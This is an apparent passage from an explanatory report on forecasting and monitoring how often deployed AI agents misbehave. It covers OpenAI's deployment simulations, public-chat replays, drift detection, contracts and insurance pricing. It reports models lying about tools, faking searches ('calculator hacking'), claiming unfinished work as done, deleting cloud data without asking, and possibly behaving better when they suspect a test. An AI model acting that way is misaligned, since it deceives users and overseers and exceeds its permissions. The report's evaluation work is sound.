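A few common behaviours largely determined whether the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than simply repeating GPT-5.2's. For lies about tools, the simulation predicted 198.2 cases per 100,000 responses, close to the actual 206.8 and far above GPT-5.2's 65.0. For fabricated facts, it predicted 127.2, but the actual rate was 322.3, so repeating GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 would have been much closer.

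### Direction and size of the changes

An operator may care more about whether the rate will rise than about its exact value. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of such changes.

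This advantage is smaller than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model failed the test, so the prompts could not show whether the failure rate would rise or fall. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9. An operator also cannot know before release which rates will change a lot.

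The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the real rates. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about the same for both, a factor of 1.5.

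The simulation should be most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. Its estimate was closer to the new model's failure rate than the old model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this contrast is due to sorting the categories by size of change, because the error from predicting no change is the size of the change itself.

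The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of responses. Their audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit finding every behaviour that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence that it does. In a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit found the one new behaviour the researchers knew about, but that behaviour was fairly common.

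OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages in these experiments. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no example.

### The largest miss

The new behaviour in GPT-5.1 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of

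$$\frac{35.2}{1.7}\approx 21.$$

Over 700,000 responses, the forecast rate would produce about 12 cases, and the actual rate about 246. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 11.0, so a company relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

Sampling error in the simulation cannot explain why the forecast was so low. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged responses. The upper end of the exact 95% interval for a count of three is 8.8, or 4.4 per 100,000, which is an eighth of the real rate.

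### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

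The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares a simulation with real use of the same model in the same period, so it measures the effect of the environment.

Suppose the refund retailer uses its old log to predict a breach rate of 0.3% for a new model. After the switch, a simulation on the new log gives 0.4%, and the real rate is 0.8%. The use of old conversations accounts for a factor of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the simulated environment accounts for a factor of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The forecast is therefore too low by a factor of about 2.7, and the environment contributes more of the error. The two factors can also cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even if the simulation is unrealistic.

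For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases. This suggests basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, although changes to the models' standing instructions could explain some of the variation.

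An operator can check its environment before a release by simulating the old model on its own log. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared the simulated rates of the two models directly, because a fault in the environment that affects both equally does not change their ratio. The retailer could turn this ratio into a forecast:

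$$r(X)\approx r(Y)\times\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(Y\to Y)}.$$

Suppose the old model breaches in 0.5% of real episodes but only 0.25% of simulated ones. If the new model breaches in 0.3% of simulated episodes, the forecast for real episodes is 0.6%, because the old model's real rate was twice its simulated rate. This works only if the simulation changes both models' rates by the same factor. A faulty simulated browser, for example, will distort the results more for a model that uses the browser more often.

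Changes to the environment can also make a forecast impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts from simulation and warned that some had significant biases. By the time GPT-5.6 appeared, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. To avoid this, operators have to keep a working copy of the old procedure until they have measured the outcomes.

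### Why agents are harder to simulate

A chat model's response depends mostly on the conversation, which the log contains. An agent also acts on tool results, which depend on the state of other systems. Suppose the retailer replays June's refund requests in December. Unless it restores the old date and order records, every purchase will appear to be more than fourteen days old, and the new model will refuse customers who were entitled to refunds in June. The simulated breach rate will then be a poor estimate of the rate in real work.

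Rebuilding every outside system as it was may be impossible. Connecting the unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because the model could cause the very harm that the operator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model write the tool results. They tested this tool simulator on about 120,000 internal tasks in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

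- the rest of the original task, so that a repeated tool call can receive the same result, including a temporary fault
- a copy of the program code from that time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that allows reading but no changes

To measure realism, they showed another model the start of a task with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

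A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rate, because a rare breach may depend on a detail that the judge overlooks. A better check is to simulate a model on its own tasks and compare the simulated rate with the real one. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the simulated and real rates of misalignment agreed "just about, within error bars". The first of the aids is least useful when the new model takes a different route from the old one, which is when an operator most needs the simulation. In later tests of new models, the judge picked the simulated continuation less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulator may have become less realistic, but OpenAI had also switched to a newer judge model.

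The coding simulations still replace only the agent's final turn, although one turn can contain many tool calls. They do not give a breach rate for whole tasks.

OpenAI has used these simulations mainly to compare models. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This agreement is encouraging, but some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result was not purely a forecast from the old model's logs.

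OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by having both models continue 54,218 internal coding tasks from the same points. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. The simulation therefore supports the claim that Astra misbehaves less on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

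### Does the model notice the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and the measured rate will then be too low. Real conversations contain fewer of the clues that give a test away, such as exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for thoughts about how somebody might grade or monitor it:

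| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

By these measures, simulated chats were almost indistinguishable from real ones. The difference from conventional tests is also large, but the 26.8% comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the runs in its group. The rate was below 5% in most of the group's other tests.

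In later coding simulations, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% across several models in the original work. Astra might therefore have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

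### What can public conversations predict?

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay public conversations such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting misbehavior rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Using the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

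*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a separate study by OpenAI staff, covered five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. It found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is too wide a margin for estimating a breach rate but can separate common problems from very rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the old WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, even though the behaviour did not exist when those conversations took place.

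Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of deception are hard to recognise without it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for responses that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, asking GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. As Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, this may be only because both methods favour models that are better in general. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI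 model hardly changed the ranking, but that model could share the same bias.

WildChat is a poor substitute for an agent's log. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work as complete. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, so the two probably come from different calculations. It is still plausible that WildChat predicts these kinds poorly, because short chats give a model few chances to misuse a tool. An auditor of the refund agent would need conversations in which customers ask for money and the agent can pay it.

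## When does a validated rate stop holding?

A validated breach rate may stop holding when the model is replaced, or when the agent stays the same but its customers, tools or rules change. A held-out test supports claims only about conditions like those it sampled.

Failures that arise naturally can also differ from those planted for a test. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tried lightweight failure monitors on natural failures. Without recalibration, the monitors ranked these failures no better than chance, much as Xiao's alarm threshold had failed on new tasks.

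### Exchangeability

A past rate can stand for a future one if the past and future episodes are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change the probability of any set of outcomes. If $Y_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ is a breach and 0 when it is clean, then

$$P(Y_1=y_1,\dots,Y_n=y_n)=P(Y_1=y_{\pi(1)},\dots,Y_n=y_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. The next episode then has the same chance of being a breach as any held-out episode had before anyone saw its outcome. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Ten episodes from one customer can be exchangeable even if they are strongly correlated.

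Some reliability guarantees depend only on this condition. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks a system each question several times, ranks its answers by frequency, and records the rank of the first acceptable answer. Given 99 labelled questions, a new question has at most a 1% chance of a worse rank than all of them. This bound holds however bad the system is, but updating the system between calibration and use invalidates it. Mouzouni recommends periodic recalibration.

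Changes around the model can affect an agent's failure rate as much as an update to the model. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and changed its harness, the software that decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. The new harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. With a tight limit on how much text the model could read, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 of 169 programming tasks. Outages can also change the rate. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online-shopping test in which usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. The agent succeeded in 27, which is 16% of all attempts but 69% of the 39 that were not interrupted.

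Changing an agent's permissions or rules can change which cases end in a breach. If the retailer raises the largest refund its agent may pay from $50 to $500, cases that used to go to a human can now end in a wrongful payment. If it shortens the refund period from fourteen days to ten, a payment on day twelve becomes a breach even though the agent behaves as before.

Users change as well. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed systems, partly because users adapt to earlier responses. For example, customers seeking refunds may learn which stories get a refund approved and share them. In ChatGPT, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Among coding agents, violated constraints became a growing share of failures.

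People can also respond to the measurement. A retailer that sees a breach rate of 0.5% may stop supervising the agent and advertise instant refunds, which attracts dishonest customers. Its engineers may rewrite the agent's instructions until the detector flags fewer episodes, which can hide breaches instead of preventing them.

### A change in the mix of requests

Suppose the refund agent breaches policy in 0.5% of ordinary requests and 4% of disputed ones, where the customer challenges a refusal. A delivery problem then raises the share of disputed requests from 5% to 20%:

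| Type of request | Breach rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Disputed | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall breach rate | | 0.675% | 1.2% |

The expected number of breaches in 20,000 episodes rises from 135 to 240, although the agent has not changed. A retailer that still used the old rate would underestimate its breaches by almost half.

Reweighting corrects this by combining the old rates with the new shares:

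$$r_{\text{new}}=\sum_k w'_k r_k=0.80\times0.5\%+0.20\times4\%=1.2\%.$$

Here $r_k$ is the breach rate for requests of type $k$, and $w'_k$ is their new share of traffic. Equivalently, we can weight each disputed episode in the old sample by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each ordinary one by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84.

The arithmetic takes little work, but the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose the old rates came from 4,000 episodes, including 200 disputed ones, 8 of which were breaches. The standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.29 percentage points, and about 90% of the new estimate's variance comes from the disputed episodes. Labelling 600 more disputed episodes would reduce the standard error to 0.17 points, about the same as a new random sample of 4,000 would give. At five minutes an episode, labelling the 600 would take 50 hours, compared with more than 330 for the new sample.

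Reweighting assumes that the rate within each type has stayed the same, but the new shares don't show whether it has. If disputes became more common because customers were copying a successful story from an internet forum, the 4% would rise too. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) makes a similar point about medical diagnosis, where both the frequency of a disease and its symptoms can change.

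Reweighting doesn't work for a new type of request, because the old log has no breach rate for it and calculating the weight would mean dividing by its old share, which is zero. Suppose refunds for gift cards now make up 2% of traffic, and the rest has a breach rate of 1.2%. The old log is compatible with any breach rate for gift cards, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.2%. If the retailer spends 25 hours reading 300 gift-card episodes and finds no breach, the rule of three limits their breach rate to about 1% and their contribution to the overall rate to about 0.02 percentage points.

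### What the log has to record

Reweighting is possible only if the log records the type of each request. A retailer that recorded only whether each episode contained a breach would know the old rate of 0.675% but could not adjust it.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study another kind of missing detail, the type of failure. For example, a driverless car's safety monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They use conservative Bayesian inference to compare logs that distinguish these failures with logs that record only that the monitor failed.

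The distinction doesn't matter until the monitor fails. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, about 10 billion more correct decisions appear to be enough to restore 95% confidence in the claimed limit when the cruder log is used. With the detailed log, it can take about 10 trillion. This is because the assessor had allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two errors. If that error then occurs, it is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one, which the cruder log doesn't show.

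When records omit the type of failure, a claim based on them can be too optimistic even if the assessor reasons cautiously. Detailed records also matter when the operation changes. Salako and Muhammad define each rate for a narrow set of driving conditions, such as a particular speed range and software version in dry daytime city traffic, and limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the environment.

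### A production agent whose reviewers changed

An agent that hasn't changed can still appear to change if different people label its work. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and Reviewer B scored about half of each batch after joining in late May.

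Within the same batches, reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Yet reviewer B was more lenient about critical failures, such as a lost session, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often. A retailer that changed reviewers in this way could see its breach rate fall sharply even if the agent had not improved.

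To separate the reviewers from the agent, Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

$$y_{irt}=\theta_t+\gamma_r+\varepsilon_{irt},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability in batch $t$, $\gamma_r$ is the effect of reviewer $r$, and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ covers everything particular to interview $i$. Comparing two reviewers on the same batch reveals the difference in their standards, and a reviewer who scores several batches links them over time. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. The adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the arrival of a stricter reviewer had hidden most of the improvement.

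The adjustment is only approximate because it assumes a constant difference between reviewers, while the actual difference varied between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared. Reviewer A's scores alone also showed an improvement, but neither check would detect both reviewers becoming more lenient together.

Zhang and Esposito then compared the two batches before each software release with the two after it. Around the April release, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points. The score hardly changed around the 16 July release and rose by 0.12 standard deviations around the 29 July release. Four batches per comparison are too few for a reliable test. A fault in the recording software may also have caused some of the apparent critical failures.

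The largest shift was a rise of 0.34 standard deviations in the adjusted score between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. It did not coincide with any release and came seven weeks after the April one. The April release may have taken time to have its full effect, somebody may have changed a setting outside the recorded code, or the vendor may have updated the model without changing its name. The candidates may also have changed, since software jobs had grown from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The recordings did not identify the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito could not compare similar interviews or determine the cause.

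They also estimated how quickly an evaluation becomes outdated. If $P$ is the variance of the latest estimate and $q$ is the variance that unexplained changes add each week, the uncertainty after $h$ weeks is $\sqrt{P+qh}$. The unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, and their figures imply a $P$ of about 0.003. After five weeks, the uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{0.003+5\times0.086^2}\approx0.20,$$

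as large as the change around the April release. The 95% interval for this period runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement also came in a few jumps, so a rate might hold for months and then fail overnight.

### Paired reruns after an update

An operator can isolate the effect of a planned update by running the old and new versions on the same requests, so that a difference in the mix of requests cannot explain the result. The total scores are not enough to judge the update, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. In a test of identifying what users wanted in 100 messages, the old system scored 75 and its replacement scored 79. The replacement got seven messages right that the old system had got wrong, but it also got three wrong that the old system had got right. If each of these ten changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the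 time.

Some outcomes change even when nothing has been updated, because language models do not always act the same way twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares coding agents on hard tasks. In the median comparison, rerunning an unchanged agent flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. A paired test therefore needs a control in which the old version runs twice. The effect Lewis found does not contradict this result, since it arose under a tight limit on text, where the handling of old tool results matters most.

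Suppose the retailer replays 2,000 disputed requests through both versions. The old version commits 80 breaches and the new one 100. The new version avoids 30 of the old breaches but adds 50 others. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. If each version were instead tested on a separate sample of 2,000 requests, equally safe versions would differ by at least 20 breaches about 13% of the time, so pairing makes the evidence stronger. If two runs of the old version also disagreed on about 70 requests, most of the individual changes would be noise, but the net increase of 20 would still need an explanation.

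This test requires 6,000 agent runs in a copy of the retailer's systems. Reviewers mainly need to read the requests that the agent paid in one run and refused in another. If there are 300 of these, reading them takes about 25 hours.

Liu and colleagues propose a fuller design for updates that change both the model and its harness. The operator runs all four combinations of old and new model and harness, first with recorded tool responses and then with live tools. For each mandatory rule, the operator counts the cases that were repaired and the cases that newly broke, and groups repeated runs of the same task when calculating the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues have not yet tried this design. A paired rerun also cannot show how customers will respond to the new version, so the retailer still needs samples from live traffic.

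### Continuing validation

A rolling held-out sample repeats the blind test on new work. Suppose the retailer labels 500 random episodes each month before anyone uses them for calibration. This takes about 42 hours, and a second person's reading of 100 of them adds about 8. At least one reviewer should continue from each month to the next, so that a change of staff isn't mistaken for a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer for the same reason. The firm in their study paid its reviewers an average of $7,806 a month.

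Changes take longer to detect with small samples. At the old breach rate of 0.675%, 500 episodes would contain about 3.4 breaches on average, compared with six at the new rate of 1.2%. With three months of samples, the retailer would have about a 60% chance of detecting the increase if it allowed a 3% chance of a false alarm.

Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to test. When sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests, the best interval is

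$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a batch and $\kappa$ converts uncertainty about the agent into a weekly cost. If a batch becomes four times as expensive, the operator should test half as often. If the drift variance becomes four times as large, it should test twice as often. They did not know $c$ or $\kappa$ for the interview agent, so they did not calculate its best interval.

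Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the retailer applies an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate to each month's sample, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. A sequential test controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the retailer checks the data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one for individual agent runs, and the same mathematics works for a stream of labelled episodes.

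The retailer starts with a score of 1. To compare a breach rate of 1.2% with the old 0.675%, it multiplies the score by 1.2/0.675 ≈ 1.78 after every breach and by 98.8/99.325 ≈ 0.995 after every clean episode. If the rate is still 0.675%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The retailer can therefore check the score after every episode and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the rate has risen to 1.2%, the alarm takes roughly 1,900 labelled episodes on average, or almost four months of samples and 160 hours of reading.

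This guarantee treats the old rate as known. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for its uncertainty by raising an alarm only when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is a lower bound on the live rate that remains valid under repeated checking, $U$ is an upper bound on the held-out rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If the held-out sample contained 27 breaches in 4,000 episodes, $U$ would be about 0.98%. A true rate of 1.2% is so close to this that proving the difference could take more than 20,000 labelled episodes. A larger held-out sample would make the test faster.

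Their method has the advantage of ignoring harmless changes. In an experiment with distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, although people would probably find it the mildest. An alarm for any change in the images would also have sounded for the harmless distortions. However, the method needs true labels, whereas software can track the mix of requests without them.

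A long period of good performance can also delay an alarm, because the version of the test for drifting conditions averages over the whole time since monitoring began. Restarting the test regularly helps, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the retailer starts a new test at every labelled episode and wants at least 5,000 episodes between false alarms on average, the threshold rises from 20 to 5,000. Detecting the same increase then takes almost three times as long.

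Control charts, a simpler alternative, raise an alarm when a result falls outside limits based on past results, and they need little beyond the labels. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares limits fixed during an initial period with rolling limits, which are updated from recent data. Rolling limits suit systems that drift naturally, but they can shift along with a slow deterioration and so fail to flag it. If the refund agent's breach rate rose by 5% of its value each month, it would go from 0.675% to 1.2% in a year without any month standing out. The retailer should therefore keep a fixed limit as well.

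Some events, such as a change to the model, tools or permissions or the arrival of a new type of request, should trigger a new validation even if no alarm has gone off. After a policy change, the retailer can first relabel old episodes under the new rule to separate the effect of the new definition from any change in the agent. Xie also lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review and suspension of a feature.

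The time and money needed for recalibration depend mainly on whether it requires new labels. Mouzouni can reuse questions with known answers, so the main cost is running the updated model again. Generating ten answers per question with GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks cost at most $84. The refund agent's new actions must be labeled, and labeling 2,000 of them would take about 167 hours. In the meantime, the retailer could require human approval for disputed refunds, where the agent breaches policy most often.

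## Who relies on these rates, and who should check them?

Labelling 2,000 refund episodes is worth 167 hours of work only if somebody acts on the result. The retailer may use the breach rate to decide whether to run the agent at all. If it buys the agent from a vendor, the two may write a rate into their contract, and an insurer may use one to set a premium. All of them have to turn the rate into money:

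$$\text{expected loss}=r\times E\times s,$$

where $r$ is the breach rate, $E$ is the exposure and $s$ is the severity, the average cost of a breach.

Suppose a wrongful refund costs the retailer $150 on average. At a breach rate of 1%, the retailer should expect to lose $30,000 over 20,000 episodes. If it had picked the configuration with the lowest measured rate from 20 equally good ones, it would typically have measured 0.46% and expected to lose $13,800. That estimate is 54% too low, and the percentage would be the same for any number of episodes and any average cost per wrongful refund.

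The severity has to be the average loss per breach, not the average refund. If the average refund is $60 but customers lie mostly about expensive goods, using $60 would understate the loss by another 60%.

### Deciding whether to deploy

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the sum of the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. Without insurance or controls, the retailer breaks even when the breach rate equals the saving per episode divided by the severity. If the agent saves $1 of staff time per episode and the severity is $150, that rate is 1/150, or 0.67%. Over 20,000 episodes, the retailer would expect to gain $6,200 at the estimated rate of 0.46%, but to lose $10,000 at the true rate of 1%.

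An honest estimate may not settle the question either. Twelve breaches in 2,000 episodes give a rate of 0.6%, just below break-even, but the 95% interval runs from 0.31% to 1.05%. Across that interval, the result ranges from a gain of about $10,700 to a loss of about $11,500.

The retailer can also decide case by case, using Xu and colleagues' rule that a person should review an action when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $2.50 and stops 80% of wrongful refunds. If it avoids an expected loss of $0.60 on an ordinary request, with a breach rate of 0.5%, and $4.80 on a disputed one, with a rate of 4%, only the disputed requests are worth reviewing.

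### Writing a rate into a contract

Suppose a vendor promises a breach rate of at most 1% and owes a rebate whenever a monthly sample of 500 episodes contains more than five breaches. If the agent's true rate is 0.6%, the vendor is keeping the promise but still has an 8% chance of owing the rebate in any month and a 65% chance of owing it at least once in a year. The vendor also has a 30% chance of avoiding the rebate in a given month when the true rate is 1.4%, which breaks the promise. The contract should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the sample or to the underlying rate, and how much evidence is needed to show a violation.

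A check of these rates should also cover actions that fail for technical reasons. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) reports a refund test in which about 36% of one model's tool calls were invalid. An invalid call can't pay a refund, so counting it as a safe outcome makes an unreliable agent look careful. Chen proposes sending such calls to a person and charging the operator a fee for each.

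Chen proves that, without the fee, an operator gains from invalid calls only when the insurance charge they avoid exceeds the value of the action plus the cost of the failure. Such an operator would also lose money on successful actions and could stop offering them, so deliberate abuse may be rare. The distorted rate is a problem even if nobody intends it. Chen also considers operators who insure a reliable model but run a cheaper one, which is a reason to name the exact model in the contract.

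### Pricing insurance from logs

Xu and colleagues want insurers to price individual episodes. Their unit of insurance combines a customer, a task and a trace (the log of one episode). The same database command may be harmless in a test system and very damaging at a bank, so a single price per AI product would make careful customers pay for risky ones. The agent must also have a defined role with limited permissions, or its past episodes won't be comparable with future ones.

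Fixed rules score each action, mainly by how hard it is to undo. A formula converts the scores into a probability of loss $p$, and the expected claim is

$$L=p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{E}\big[\min(\max(S-D,0),\,C)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the severity, $D$ is the deductible, $C$ is the policy limit, $\rho$ is the share the customer bears, and $v$ is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent.

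In one of their examples, a coding agent reads six files, edits a program, tests it and then changes a live database without a trial run. The formula gives a 22.1% probability of loss, almost all of it from the database change. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5%, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, plus a $50 fee. The calculation uses $18,327 as the average for the worst cases, which seems too low. If losses average $29,200 and occur 22% of the time, the worst 5% of cases must average at least $29,200, and the premium would be roughly $15,600 or more.

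The 22.1% comes from a default setting of the formula, not an observed frequency. Insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues base severities on scenarios and use 31 public cases to set the scale. They tested the method on 25,000 artificial episodes and on 1,000 real runs of coding agents paired with invented customers. On the artificial episodes, pricing by trace reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569. The simulator had generated each trace from the same hidden failure probability that determined the correct price, so this result mostly shows that the method can recover that probability from simulated data.

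A second test held out one type of customer at a time. For financial customers, the hardest type, the error on the real runs fell from $6,080 to $1,890. But the "correct" losses came from the researchers' own rules, and the price used many of the same inputs as those rules. The test therefore shows that the pricing carries over to a new type of customer under those rules, but not that such customers would suffer those losses.

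Experts checked 300 of the labels and left 295 unchanged, but they fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit does not confirm the size of the losses, and they offer their results as a comparison of policies, not as final insurance rates.

In that comparison, accurate premiums alone left the worst losses unchanged. Reviewing 18.8% of the real runs, chosen by expected loss, reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Stopping every dangerous type of tool call required more interventions and prevented less loss. These figures also depend on the invented losses.

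### Simulated deployments and prices per action

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that past losses will ever predict agents' failures well, because the technology changes too fast. They propose that insurers who do not yet have tables of past claims estimate the probability of failure by testing the current system in simulations of its real work. Deliberate attacks on the system would indicate how severe a failure could be, and records of actual use would supply the exposure. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has a commercial interest in this market.

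Simulated rates describe the agent that the insurer is about to cover, but their accuracy has been mixed. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, for example, was too low by a factor of 21. Logs of real use are a necessary check on simulated rates, even if the logs are a few months old.

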